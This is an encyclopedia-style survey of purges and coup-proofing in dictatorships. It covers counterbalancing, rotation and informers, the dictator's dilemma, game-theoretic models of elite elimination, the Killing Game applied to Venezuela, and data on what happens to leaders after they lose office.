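# Purges of potential rivals and coup-proofing in authoritarian regimes

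## What purges and coup-proofing are

A purge is a ruler's forced removal of a member of the ruling elite by dismissal, imprisonment, exile or killing. Coup-proofing is the wider set of measures a ruler takes to make a coup harder to attempt and less likely to succeed. Purges are one tool of coup-proofing, and both are ordinary features of dictatorship, ancient and modern.

Purges are puzzling because they fall on people the ruler needs. No dictator rules alone, as Egorov and Sonin point out in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), because somebody has to command the troops, run the ministries and keep the population down. Yet Francisco Macías Nguema, the first president of Equatorial Guinea, had an estimated ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. In 1979 his nephew, the deputy defence minister, feared he would be next, overthrew him and had him executed by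 firing squad (Goldring and Matthews, *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, 2021). Few rulers go as far as Macías, but many dictators purge from time to time even when the elite poses no threat, as Baturo and Olar note in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (2026).

### Who removes dictators

Political scientists use the term "ruling coalition" for the people whose support keeps a dictator in power and who could remove him if they acted together. When Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, his coalition consisted of his late father's comrades-in-arms, leading businessmen and officials of the ruling Baath Party. His father had assembled it for him and had spent his last years eliminating men who might have contested the succession.

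When members of the coalition do turn on the ruler, they usually attempt a coup, which is an illegal effort by people inside the regime, usually with soldiers, to remove the ruler. A coup needs few people. Edward Luttwak's 1968 handbook, which shaped most later thinking on coups, describes a small group that seizes a critical part of the state and uses it to force the government out of the rest. That description excludes mass protests, which come from outside the regime, and assassinations, because an assassin may kill the ruler without taking control of anything.

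Coups also account for most cases in which dictators lose power by force. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by non-constitutional means, meaning anything other than natural death, election, the vote of a ruling body or hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. Regime insiders removed 205 of these (68 per cent), popular uprisings brought down 32, and 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

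Svolik applies the word "coup" to any forced removal by an insider, with or without soldiers, so the count includes both Leonid Brezhnev's ousting of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the officers' overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966. The 68 per cent is a share of irregular exits only. It excludes dictators who died of natural causes or handed power to a son, so it does not mean that two thirds of all dictators are removed by their colleagues. People often quote the figure without mentioning this restriction.

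Some dictators become so powerful that their allies can no longer threaten them. Svolik describes a ruler who starts as first among equals and gradually takes more power, while his allies let each step pass because they are unsure whether a rebellion would succeed. If he gains enough power, the result is personalist rule, a dictatorship in which one person, rather than a party or army, controls appointments and force. Joseph Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi all reached that position, and their inner circles never overthrew them. Stalin died after a stroke, a foreign invasion removed Hussein, and a popular uprising ended Qaddafi's rule.

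Purges are different from mass repression, although the same police may carry out both. Svolik distinguishes the ruler's problem with the elite, which he calls power-sharing, from the problem with the excluded majority, which he calls control. Mass repression is part of control and has far more victims than purges. Geddes, Wright and Frantz estimate in *How Dictatorships Work* that dictatorships have committed nearly 85 per cent of mass killings by governments since the fall of the Berlin Wall. Purges can also hinder mass repression, since a ruler who purges the security forces heavily weakens the forces he uses against civilians. Sudduth (2021), in *Purging Militaries*, found that governments that had purged more than a hundred officers at once in the previous five years killed fewer civilians, while purges in general had no clear effect.

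### The measures

The concept of coup-proofing comes from Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria that defines it as the actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, wanted to explain how rulers had come to last in a region where coups had been common. Plotters attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states between 1949 and 1980, and half succeeded; Syria had three in 1949 alone. Yet when he wrote, Hafez al-Asad had held Syria since 1970 and Saddam Hussein had been president of Iraq since 1979, despite military defeats that might have been expected to end their rule. Quinlivan listed five common elements of coup-proofing, taken from Donald Horowitz's 1985 work on ethnic conflict: special loyalties, a parallel military, overlapping security agencies, technical training for the regular army, and money. Later writers have added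 others, most importantly the rotation of officials.

A ruler who fears the army can build a second armed force to check it, which scholars call counterbalancing. The aim is to have armed organisations that are "mutually suspicious", a phrase Powell (2017) repeats. The second force has to be based close to the palace, carry the same heavy weapons as regular units and report to the ruler without going through the defence ministry, so that anyone planning to march on the capital must plan for a battle. It does not have to be able to win a civil war. Hafez al-Asad used the Defence Companies, commanded by his brother Rifaat, for this purpose. Asad fell ill in late 1983 and came to suspect that Rifaat, who had four brigades in and around Damascus, was trying to succeed him. He brought up his Special Forces and part of an armoured division to face Rifaat's brigades, and Rifaat backed down after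 weeks of stand-off. Asad survived the threat from one counterbalancing force because he had others.

Rotation means moving commanders and ministers to new posts every couple of years, before they can acquire clients, favours to call in and subordinates who owe them their jobs. Baturo and Olar report that President Berdimuhamedow of Turkmenistan changed his security chief seven times in fifteen years and his defence minister five times.

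Promotion by family, tribe or sect gives the ruler officers who expect to share his fate if he falls, but these groups can be too small to fill the security forces. Alawites, the religious minority to which the Asads belong, were about 12 per cent of Syria's population, and men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 per cent of Syrians. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them per 1,000 inhabitants, while a conflict like the one in Northern Ireland may require as many as 20. Saddam Hussein's own tribe was 0.1 per cent of Iraqis, far too small to man a single division. So rulers give trusted kin the posts from which someone could launch or stop a coup, and recruit more loosely elsewhere. In Iraq, so many of those posts went to men from Saddam's home town, Tikrit, that in 1976 the embarrassed leadership banned public figures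 from using surnames that revealed their tribe or locality.

Informers and competing security agencies are meant to detect plots before anyone acts on them. The argument for having several agencies is that a single one could itself attempt a coup. In June 1973, the Baath Party's security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew Iraq's rulers. He was the regime's only security chief, so nobody was watching him. Iraq then added more agencies. One of them, with 5,000 staff, could place agents at every level of the armed forces, and all of them used informers, including some inside the groups the regime trusted most.

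These measures cost money, and rulers also use payment itself to secure loyalty. Ibn Saud, the founder of Saudi Arabia, rewarded loyal tribes with gold and rifles long before anyone found oil there. His successors have had oil revenue to spend on subsidies and on better pay for the forces that protect them.

Technical training is a surprising item on Quinlivan's list, because many frightened rulers prefer incompetent officers. Quinlivan argues that a well-trained officer can estimate how much force it would take to beat the parallel army, and will see that he needs more units on his side. Adding units means more conspirators and more messages between them, which makes it more likely that one of the security agencies will hear of the plot.

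A purge removes a dangerous person from the elite, while the other measures leave him there and try to make him harmless. After the Baath Party seized power in Iraq in 1968, it cleared suspect officers from the army and replaced them with party members, under the motto "Who does not take our path stays at home with his wife." A purge can also provoke the coup it was meant to prevent. On 24 July 2023, President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger decided at a cabinet meeting to dismiss the head of his presidential guard, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, and two days later Tchiani overthrew him.

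Quinlivan's description of coup-proofing is stronger than his evidence that it works. He treats the survival of his three regimes as showing that the methods succeed, without comparing them to regimes that used the same methods and fell. Powell cites several later statistical studies that do find that coup-proofing makes coups less likely. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) add that the best method depends on who is plotting, because senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different motives and means. But *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that although elaborate coup-proofing stops one coup from following another and keeps rulers in office for years longer, the underlying risk stays high.

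### What counts as a purge

The mildest step a ruler can take against a powerful subordinate is to move him to another post of similar rank. Between 1994 and 2020, Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus replaced eight heads of the KGB, his security police. Two became secretary of the Security Council, one became defence minister, two became ambassadors, two took over large state companies, and one retired. Baturo and Olar call this a reshuffle and argue that it is a separate strategy from dismissal because the official keeps a stake in the regime. Harsher measures range from demotion and dismissal to exile, prison and execution.

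Matthews, in *Political purges and their importance for dictators* (2022), complains that scholars in his field have never agreed where on this scale a purge begins. He proposes treating a purge as two decisions. The ruler first chooses whether to demote the target or expel him from the regime. If the ruler expels him, he then decides whether to leave the target alone or to exile, imprison or kill him.

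Definitions of a purge differ on cases such as Vladimir Putin's 2024 transfer of his defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, to the post of Security Council secretary. Sudduth counts any dismissal, replacement, demotion, forced resignation, arrest or killing of people with access to armed force. Taken literally, that definition would probably include Shoigu's removal from the defence ministry. Goldring and Matthews would not count it, because they require that the person lose every leadership post in state, party and army. For Baturo and Olar it was a reshuffle. They also consider speed and scale, so a ruler who sacks half the cabinet in a day has carried out a purge, but not if he sacks the same ministers one at a time over several years, even though the result may be the same. The Banks archive, a long-running collection of country statistics, counts only jailings and executions, but it also includes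 the ruler's victims from the opposition outside the regime, which blurs the line between purge and repression.

Definitions of a purge differ partly because researchers ask different questions. Scholars of political violence have reason to count only removals that involve at least imprisonment. But a ruler can concentrate power without hurting anyone. Sudduth gives the example of Paul Biya of Cameroon, who tightened his hold on the military by repeatedly dismissing rivals peacefully. A definition that requires violence would exclude him. A definition that includes every dismissal risks counting routine turnover, because about one in seven top officials in the median dictatorship loses his position in a given year.

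Many of these cases are hard to classify because no one can observe the ruler's motive. Rulers say that the general they removed was incompetent or corrupt, which is sometimes true. Sudduth includes every removal and records the apparent reasons, so that other researchers can drop the cases they distrust. This seems better because it is easier to filter a broad list than to recover cases missing from a narrow one.

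The definition of a purge greatly affects how many are counted. Goldring and Matthews followed 572 members of sixteen ruling bodies, including the Soviet Politburo and Saddam Hussein's Revolutionary Command Council, between 1922 and 2020. Rulers purged 91 of them. Of these, 28 suffered no further punishment within three years, 10 went into exile, 31 went to prison or house arrest, and 22 were killed by the state. Counting only jailings and executions would have left out 38 cases. The proportions are not worldwide rates, because the sixteen bodies are not a random sample and more than a quarter of the members sat in the Soviet Politburo. Still, execution is probably not the typical outcome of a purge.

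### The evidence and its common weakness

Researchers learn about purges from different kinds of records. For some regimes they have party archives and army personnel files, or tapes and documents captured by an invading army. The Khmer Rouge left prison registers and confessions. For older monarchies researchers use dynastic histories, and for a country as closed as North Korea they have little beyond state media, foreign intelligence and the accounts of people who got out. Datasets that cover many dictatorships rely mostly on newspapers and reference works. Sudduth had to drop seven countries for lack of information. She argues that missing information is less of a problem for the rest than it might seem, because rulers want purges to be public as a warning to others. That is plausible for an army chief of staff but less so for a colonel in a provincial garrison.

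Plots and loyalty are both hidden, and more detail about who was purged, and when, does not reveal them. A careful conspirator behaves like a loyal officer until the day of the coup, so the ruler cannot reliably tell them apart. Fear makes this harder because frightened subordinates all profess devotion (the "dictator's dilemma"). Historians face the same difficulty. A secret police file records what the police suspected, or what they thought the ruler wanted to read. A confession may contain only what the interrogator demanded, and a ruler who has killed a colleague has a strong reason to announce a conspiracy whether or not there was one.

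This makes it hard to sort purges by what triggered them. In an informed purge, the ruler starts from a known or suspected plotter and follows that person's connections. In a preventive purge, he removes people who could plot, without information that any of them is doing so. The two can look identical in written records, because preventive purges usually come with an accusation too. If no coup follows, the purge may have stopped a plot, or there may never have been one.

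## Theory: why a ruler attacks capable allies

### Fear hides disloyalty

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma in a 1998 book on the political economy of dictatorship. People who fear a ruler avoid saying or doing anything that might displease him, so they praise him whether they support him or not. He therefore cannot tell his supporters from his enemies, and frightening people more makes this harder. Wintrobe concluded that the more power a dictator has, the more reason he has to be afraid.

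In December 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Communist ruler of Romania, addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in the Bucharest square where tens of thousands had cheered him in 1968. The crowd jeered, and film shows his shock. He was dead within four days. Egorov and Sonin add that he had apparently also overestimated his support in the army and the security services.

In *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) turned Wintrobe's argument into a model. Let p be the chance that a ruler is popular, and q the chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler out of fear. People always cheer a popular ruler, so a ruler who hears cheers should put the chance that he is popular at p / (p + (1 − p)q). If p is 40 per cent and fear is low, with q at 10 per cent, cheering raises his estimate to 87 per cent. If fear pushes q up to 90 per cent, he learns almost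 nothing from the cheering, which raises his estimate only to 43 per cent.

Wintrobe's conclusion does not quite follow from this, because a repressive state also makes it easier to call out the security forces. In the model, a very repressive ruler calls them out whenever he is in doubt, which is often wasteful but keeps him in power. A mild ruler can trust public displays of support, and so can his opponents, who leave him alone. The ruler in danger is the moderately repressive one who was probably unpopular to begin with. He gambles that the support he sees is real, as Ceauşescu did, and sometimes loses power because it is not.

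This model describes a ruler and the public, and it applies only roughly to a ruler and his generals. In the model, the opposition knows no more about the public mood than the ruler does, whereas a general knows whether he is plotting. But the ruler's choice is similar. He can purge people who may be harmless, or leave them in place and risk a coup. If purging does him little harm, he will tend to purge preventively, and the likeliest targets are officers with troops near the capital, a following of their own and the ability to organise a coup.

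### Promises nobody can enforce

Even a ruler who knew that all his allies were loyal today would have to worry about next year. Both sides would gain from a bargain in which he promises not to purge them and they promise not to overthrow him, but a dictatorship has no independent court to enforce it. Svolik built his 2009 model of power-sharing on this commitment problem. In the model, the allies' only real sanction against a ruler who takes more than his share is to remove him, and they can lose the ability to do even that. The ruler likewise cannot punish a traitor who has overthrown him, as Egorov and Sonin point out.

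The same difficulty arises when a man trying to seize power promises supporters later rewards, because once in office he is tempted to break his word. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) shows that an absolute leader can recruit only limited support, because people foresee that he may cheat them. He does better by organising his supporters into a court that could bring him down. Each of them can then trust his promises, because cheating any one of them would put the leader's position at risk.

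Meng's *Accessing the State* makes the related argument that formal institutions restrain a dictator only if they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers. The problem with both solutions is that an ally is safe from the ruler only while he can hurt the ruler. A defence minister with his own loyal divisions has some protection against a purge, but the ruler then has a good reason to take the divisions away. If the minister expects this, he has a reason to act first, even if neither man was disloyal at the start.

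A ruler who thinks ahead, however, has reason to limit purges, because repeated purges destroy his advantage over a challenger. Members of the inner circle normally prefer the ruler because he has already chosen them, while a challenger might drop them after the coup. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) models the extreme case, in which members are as unsure of their future under the ruler as under his challenger. The ruler then has to match the challenger's best offer and has nothing left to spend as he likes. Zeilberger draws the odd corollary that members of the inner circle may have a reason to permit purges, because uncertainty raises what the ruler must pay them.

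### The coalition example

In 2008, Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled what can happen when nobody can make a binding promise and everyone knows it. Each person has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half the total power of those who remain can permanently eliminate the rest without any loss to itself. Everyone wants above all to survive, and then to hold as large a share of the remaining power as possible.

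If three people have powers of 3, 4 and 5, nobody has a majority of the total of 12, but any two can eliminate the third. If the two weaker people eliminate the strongest, the one with power 4 then holds more than half of the remaining 7 and eliminates the one with power 3. If the strongest instead joins either of the others to eliminate the third, he then eliminates his partner. The weaker member of any pair would be the next victim, so he refuses to join, and all three survive.

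Suppose a fourth person with power 10 joins the three who have powers 3, 4 and 5. The total is now 22, so a majority needs more than 11. The three weaker people have 12 between them, enough to eliminate the newcomer. They can do so safely because afterwards they return to the three-way stand-off, which none of them can gain by breaking. The newcomer cannot save himself by allying with one or two of them. He would be stronger than his partners (even 4 and 5 together have only 9) and could eliminate them afterwards, and they know it. The three therefore eliminate him even though he has not betrayed anyone or planned to. This is a coup if he is the ruler, and a purge if he is a powerful general and one of the other three is the ruler.

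Who is eliminated depends on the whole balance of power, though, so strength does not always make a man a target. Even small changes in that balance can get a secure man killed. With a power of 13 instead of 10, the newcomer would hold more than half of the total of 25 and could eliminate everyone else. If the original three had powers of 3, 4 and 4, the two equals could eliminate the weakest and then live together, because neither would have more than half.

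The example assumes that everyone knows exactly how strong everyone else is and that attacks never fail. *Frenemies* (Cuttner 2021) models a ruler who may lose the fight he starts. Beating a strong ally brings him more power than beating a weak one, but he is less likely to succeed. A ruler who is weak relative to his allies attacks the weaker of two when they are nearly equal. When the gap between them is large, he attacks the stronger, because the weaker has too little power worth taking. Allies who band together for protection may provoke an attack, because defeating several at once would bring him more power. Both weak and strong rulers purge in this model, so a purge is poor evidence that a ruler is secure, although researchers often use it that way.

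### Why innocent people die

The coalition example works with perfect information. When information is poor, the victims also include people who are neither plotters nor especially powerful.

Suppose 5 of 100 officers are plotting, and the security service flags 80 per cent of plotters but also 20 per cent of loyal officers. It will flag 4 of the 5 plotters and 19 of the 95 loyal officers, so 19 of the 23 officers on its list will be innocent. Most are innocent because loyal officers far outnumber plotters. Even if the service judged 95 per cent of each group correctly, half the officers on its list would be innocent.

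Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, argue that a ruler may know all this and still go ahead. The ruler believes he is safe as long as enemies make up less than some share of the population, and he removes people until they do. If *a* is the share of enemies, *t* the share he can tolerate and *g* the proportion of flagged people who are guilty, he has to remove a fraction (*a* − *t*) / (*g* − *t*) of the population. An earlier version of the paper, *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (2007), contains the full derivation. In the officer example, *a* is 5 per cent and *g* is 4 out of 23, or about 17 per cent. If the ruler can tolerate 3 per cent, he has to remove about 14 officers, of whom 11 or 12 are loyal. With perfect information, he would need to remove about two.

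Gregory and colleagues made the model for ordinary citizens and state that they are not explaining Stalin's purge of his political rivals. The difference matters because an experienced general is harder to replace than a farm worker, and the ruler usually knows him personally. But the arithmetic of the list is the same for any group in which plotters are rare.

They compare the model with Stalin's campaigns of mass repression. In 1930 the targets were kulaks, the better-off peasants, whom officials could recognise by their land and livestock. The Politburo complained when local officials seized the property of middling peasants by mistake. The orders of 1937 named vague groups such as "anti-Soviet elements", and the leadership openly accepted errors. Stalin told the party that the purpose was served even if only 5 per cent of those killed were really enemies. The police executed or imprisoned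 about a third of those they arrested in 1930, and 85 per cent in 1937.

The direction of that change fits the model, in which worse information leads to more convictions per arrest, but its size does not. The model assumes that enemies are a minority, that the police are right more often than wrong and, for simplicity, that they arrest people at random. Under those assumptions, the police always convict fewer than half of the people they arrest. A rate of 85 per cent suggests instead that the police had largely given up sorting the innocent from the guilty.

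Gregory and colleagues judge that Stalin was more secure in 1937 than in 1930, which in their model should have meant fewer victims. They argue that he also saw more enemies by then and had worse information about them, and that these changes outweighed his greater security. That may be right, but they did not independently measure his security, the number of enemies he saw, or the quality of his information, so a fall in the number of victims could have fitted the model just as well.

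### Purges as a way to make officials work

All of these arguments treat a purge as a ruler's defence against people who might remove him. In *Mass Purges*, Montagnes and Wolton (2019) offer a different explanation for purges that reach thousands or millions of party members and officials, most of whom could not overthrow a ruler. They argue that the ruler purges to frighten his subordinates into working harder and to replace unsuitable ones. He can see who met the quota, but not who is committed to the regime and who joined for the special shops and reserved jobs. Committed officials try harder and fail less often, so failure is a sign, though an unreliable one, that an official is an opportunist.

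Suppose a ruler has 100 officials, half of them committed. The committed ones succeed 60 per cent of the time and the opportunists 40 per cent. Fifty officials fail, 20 of them committed. If the ruler replaces all fifty with recruits of whom half are committed, he ends up with 55 committed officials. Suppose instead that he punishes failure with a labour camp rather than dismissal, and everyone works harder, raising the success rates to 90 and 70 per cent. Only 20 officials fail, 5 of them committed. He replaces those 20 and again has 55 committed officials. The harsher purge produces much more work and fewer victims, but it leaves the staff no more committed than dismissal would, because more opportunists succeed and keep their posts.

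More violence improves the staff when violence is low and the ruler still spares some officials who fail. Greater fear makes failure stronger evidence against an official, so the ruler purges more of those who fail, which frightens the rest further. He targets successful officials only at very high levels of violence, and only if the recruits are clearly better than the staff. Even then, he first removes everyone who failed.

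The theory fits the routine purges of the Soviet Communist Party fairly well. These began in 1919, leaders tried to hold them at regular intervals, and the most common accusation was opportunism. Montagnes and Wolton exclude the Great Terror of 1936–38 from their list of mass purges because of its peculiarities, though they discuss it separately. They also treat the shaping of a ruler's inner circle as a different subject, so their theory is an alternative to the others mainly for purges of lower officials. Such purges do not always select the right people. Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath, in *Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?*, find that when corruption is so easy to detect that nobody steals during the campaign, a mass purge leaves a higher proportion of corrupt officials than before.

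### Telling the theories apart

The theories differ most clearly in what they predict for a general who has just won a war. If rulers purge to motivate people, his success should protect him in all but the most violent purges. If they purge because of the commitment problem, he is in more danger than before, because victory has given him prestige and a devoted army. If they purge because they have poor information, they have no particular reason to single him out. This last theory predicts many loyal victims, and more where the police guess badly. Who is purged depends on what the police treat as suspicious, which in some models is a connection to known suspects.

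This test is harder to apply in practice. The motivation theory also allows for successful people being killed when violence is extreme, so the most violent purges are the least useful for distinguishing it from the other theories. A ruler who fears capable generals may also have appointed weak ones from the start. There would then be few capable generals to purge, and the records would make it look as if capability did not raise a general's risk of being purged.

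Power is also difficult to measure. No source records whether a Politburo member had a power of 4 or 5, and a historian who already knows who died can usually find numbers that produce the result. The number of enemies is equally hard to measure, since Gregory and colleagues accept the dictator's own view of who counts as one. They say they have not proved that Stalin reasoned in the way they model, only that three campaigns are consistent with it. Egorov and Sonin likewise warn against mistaking a game between a dictator and a subordinate for a description of a real dictatorship. The models establish that a ruler who cares only about keeping power can have reason to destroy loyal and useful colleagues, so such a purge does not by itself show that he was mad or that they were plotting.

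## Theory and records: killing or sparing a defeated rival

A ruler who has beaten a rival must decide whether to kill or spare him. In the coalition example, the winners eliminated the loser because doing so had no downside for them. In practice, killing a beaten rival can put a ruler in serious danger, because it gives the next man who beats the ruler a reason to kill him too. Egorov and Sonin modeled this choice in *The Killing Game* (2005; final version 2015).

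### The Killing Game

The players are a ruler, a rival and a supply of people who might become rivals later. In each period when the ruler has a rival, the two fight, and the ruler wins with a fixed probability. The winner holds office for that period and then either executes or spares the loser. A spared loser fights the winner again in the next period. After an execution, there is no fight in the next period unless a new rival appears, which also happens with a fixed probability. Being executed is worse for the loser than only losing any future in office, and the winner has a slight moral aversion to killing. Everyone knows who has executed whom.

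There is always a stable pattern, or equilibrium, in which every winner executes every loser. If a winner expects to be killed when he loses, whether or not he has spared others, he gains nothing from mercy. Sparing his rival only guarantees a fight next period that he could probably have avoided.

In a sparing equilibrium, which exists only under a certain condition, winners who have never executed anyone spare losers who have never executed anyone, but a ruler who has killed a rival is executed when he loses. This threat is believable because the conqueror is afraid to let a killer live. The killer already expects to die if he loses again, so he would have no reason to show mercy if he won. By executing him, the conqueror becomes a killer too. One execution can therefore start a long chain of them, so the 2005 draft predicts that executions will cluster along a line of succession.

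In equilibrium, a winner is certain to execute the loser if and only if he expects certain execution if he loses. His character matters little, and the same man might kill his rivals in one country and spare them in another. The pattern of killing is also hard for a country to end, because a change like the end of executions in Moscow and Beijing requires people to stop expecting what they have always seen. The model does not explain how that happens.

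### When sparing is possible

Whether a winner spares his rival depends on how much he gains from the quiet period and how likely he is to suffer for it later. Suppose office is worth 1 per period, a gain next period is worth 0.9 of the same gain today, the incumbent wins 60 per cent of fights, and the winner has almost no moral aversion to killing. Holding office for ever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10.

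A winner who spares his rival will fight him every period, and the office will pass back and forth between them. They split the total value of holding office, which is 10, and the present ruler gets slightly more than half because the incumbent is more likely to win each fight. If the discount factor β is 0.9 and the incumbent's chance of winning p is 0.6, the present ruler's share is ½ × [1/(1 − β) + (2p − 1)/(1 − β(2p − 1))], or 5.12.

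A winner who kills loses his office and his life only if a new rival appears and beats him. If new rivals appear with probability 0.2, the chance of this in each period is λ = 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Let *D* be the harm of being executed. Counting from the next period, since he holds office in the current one either way, killing is worth (1 − λ − λ*D*)/(1 − β(1 − λ)). If *D* were zero, that would be 5.35, or 0.227 more than sparing. Each unit of *D* reduces it by 0.465, which is the chance that someone eventually executes him, discounted for delay. Sparing therefore becomes possible once *D* exceeds 0.227/0.465, or about 0.49.

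If new rivals appear with probability 0.05, the result is very different.

| | New rival with probability 0.2 | New rival with probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Killer's risk of losing office and life, per period | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Value of sparing | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| Value of killing if *D* were zero | 5.35 | 8.31 |
| Gain from killing before counting *D* | 0.227 | 3.18 |
| Discounted chance that the killer is executed | 0.465 | 0.169 |
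| *D* above which sparing is possible | about 0.49 | about 18.8 |

In the first case, a ruler will spare his rival if he dreads execution as much as losing half a period in office. In the second, he must dread it almost twice as much as he would value ruling forever. When few people could challenge him, killing one of them removes most of the danger, and he is unlikely to face anyone who could punish him for it. When there are many, another soon replaces the dead rival. If new rivals appear with a probability above about 0.22, a ruler may spare his rival even if *D* is zero, because a spared loser can return to office.

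The 2005 draft therefore predicts more killing in countries where few people can contend for power. In a hereditary monarchy, for example, only members of the dynasty can claim the throne, and Ottoman sultans had their brothers killed.

The same formulas also suggest that strong rulers are more tempted to kill, because they seldom lose and so seldom suffer for their killings. If the ruler wins 90 per cent of fights instead of 60, and new rivals appear with probability 0.2, the penalty attached to execution has to exceed about 11 before sparing becomes possible. Effective coup-proofing could therefore make a ruler more dangerous to the rivals he defeats, although it also leaves him with fewer serious rivals.

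Even when the condition for sparing rivals is met, the killing equilibrium still exists, and the model does not determine which of the two a country will follow. The model also leaves out prison and exile, which can give a winner some of the quiet he would get from killing, with less risk of retaliation.

### Venezuela, 1830–1964

Egorov and Sonin use Venezuela between 1830 and 1964 to illustrate the equilibrium in which winners spare defeated rivals. Power changed hands dozens of times, and former rulers returned to office 14 times, yet no winner executed the man he had replaced. José Antonio Páez, the first president, took up arms against one of his successors in 1848 and lost. The government imprisoned him and then let him go into exile. He returned a decade later and ruled as a dictator from 1861 to 1863.

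Venezuela's winners spared defeated rivals even though they had good reason to expect them to return, and some did. This makes Venezuela a better illustration of the model than a country where spared rivals retired peacefully. For much of the nineteenth century, contenders for power came from among regional strongmen with their own armed followers, so killing one would not have brought much peace. In the model, sparing a rival is easiest under these conditions.

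Venezuela is only one country, and Egorov and Sonin picked it because it fits their theory. It also abolished the death penalty for all crimes in 1863, earlier than almost anywhere else. A general who had just seized power could have ignored that law, so abolition may have resulted from the custom of sparing rivals rather than caused it, but it is hard to tell which. A larger problem is that the sparing equilibrium depends on the threat that a ruler who kills his rival will be killed in turn. No Venezuelan ruler executed his predecessor, so the record cannot show whether the next winner would have executed him for it.

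### What happens to leaders who lose office

A threat of retaliation can restrain a ruler only if losing office is sometimes dangerous and sometimes safe. The broadest figures come from *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008), which covers 2,130 leaders of 164 countries, including democracies, between 1919 and 2003. Goemans recorded the most severe thing that happened to each leader within a year of leaving office. He chose that limit so that, as far as possible, any punishment would be for the leader's actions in power and not for later ones.

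| Manner of leaving | Unpunished | Exile | Prison or house arrest | Killed | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1,200 (92%) | 65 (5%) | 32 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 1,298 |
| Irregular | 93 (20%) | 192 (41%) | 105 (22%) | 83 (18%) | 473 |

A regular exit follows the country's rules or conventions, such as when a leader loses an election, reaches a term limit or retires. An irregular exit breaks those rules or conventions and nearly always involves force or the threat of it. All but one of the leaders in the data who died violently had left office irregularly.

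These figures give a ruler good reason to fear a coup, but they overstate how often winners execute losers. Irregular exits include assassinations, in which no one captured the leader before deciding his fate, and a few dozen removals by foreign forces. The share of leaders executed by a victorious rival within a year must therefore be below 18 per cent. Exile was more than twice as common as death.

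The data also leave out the fates of most leaders who died naturally in office or left because of illness. This omission is reasonable in a study of what happens after leaving office, but it removes the rulers for whom killing rivals worked best. Stalin, for example, had many of his colleagues shot and died in power, so he is not among the leaders a successor could have punished.

Dictators fare worse after losing power than leaders in general. Escribà-Folch's *Accountable for what?* (2013) finds that 47 per cent of dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2004 were jailed, died violently or were forced into exile. Personalist rulers were more likely than other autocrats to be killed or to flee, which Escribà-Folch attributes to their lack of regular succession procedures and to the way they concentrate power and buy loyalty. Military and personalist rulers were more likely to be jailed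 than monarchs or the leaders of single-party regimes. Economic crises and military defeats also raised the risk of prison.

Rulers who seize power irregularly are also the most likely to lose it that way. Goemans estimates that an otherwise average autocrat who stayed at peace had about a 21 per cent chance of irregular removal within five years if he had taken power irregularly, and about 14 per cent if he had taken office by the rules. For a parliamentary leader who had entered by the rules, the chance was 5 per cent. Rulers who seize power therefore have the most reason to care how a winner treats a loser.

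Dictators' fates also depend on who replaces them. If a democracy follows, rulers of party and military regimes are much more likely than personalist rulers to escape punishment. In an earlier study of dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2000, Escribà-Folch (2008) argued that their fate depends mainly on the opposition's strength and the international setting. Companion research by Escribà-Folch found that punishment was more likely in regions with many dictatorships and less likely when more of the world was democratic, a surprising result if democracies are good at bringing dictators to justice.

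A departing dictator can sometimes protect himself with a constitution. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, studied democratic transitions between 1875 and 2004 and found that dictators who left the new democracy with a constitution of their own making were less likely to suffer severe punishment. This partly solves the commitment problem, because a promise of safety is more credible when the old regime has written the rules that its successors must follow. This protection is of little use to a dictator whose rivals overthrow him in a coup and discard the constitution.

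### Why winners kill the men they do

Egorov and Sonin explain an execution by what the winner expects to happen to himself. Debs (2010) instead starts from the loser's abilities. Nobody can hold a deposed leader to a promise never to use force again, so those who removed him may eliminate him while they can. The greater his capacity for violence, the greater his risk of death once he is out. Debs developed the point for military rulers in *Living by the Sword and Dying by the Sword?* (2016). A deposed general's skill in violence threatens a new dictator more than an elected successor, because elections do not reward that skill. A military dictator can therefore expect to be safer if a democracy replaces him.

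Escribà-Folch's results partly fit this account, since military rulers do better than personalist ones when democracy follows. But both theories could explain why a personalist ruler is in more danger. If he controls the army himself, he may have as great a capacity for violence as a general, and he may also have killed more rivals. Separating the theories would require comparing losers who were equally dangerous but differed in whether they had executed rivals. Debs's argument gives the winner no particular reason to treat these two groups differently, whereas in the sparing equilibrium the winner would kill only those who had executed rivals.

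### How dangerous a spared rival is

Both explanations assume that a living rival is a threat, and research on exile supports this. In *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022) followed 91 leaders who went into exile after upheavals between 1970 and 2014, and found that 58 per cent had returned home. They were away for an average of 2,416 days, or about six and a half years, but the times varied widely. Archbishop Makarios of Cyprus lost power in a coup in July 1974 and was back as president five months later, while Goukouni Oueddei of Chad waited 27 years to return home.

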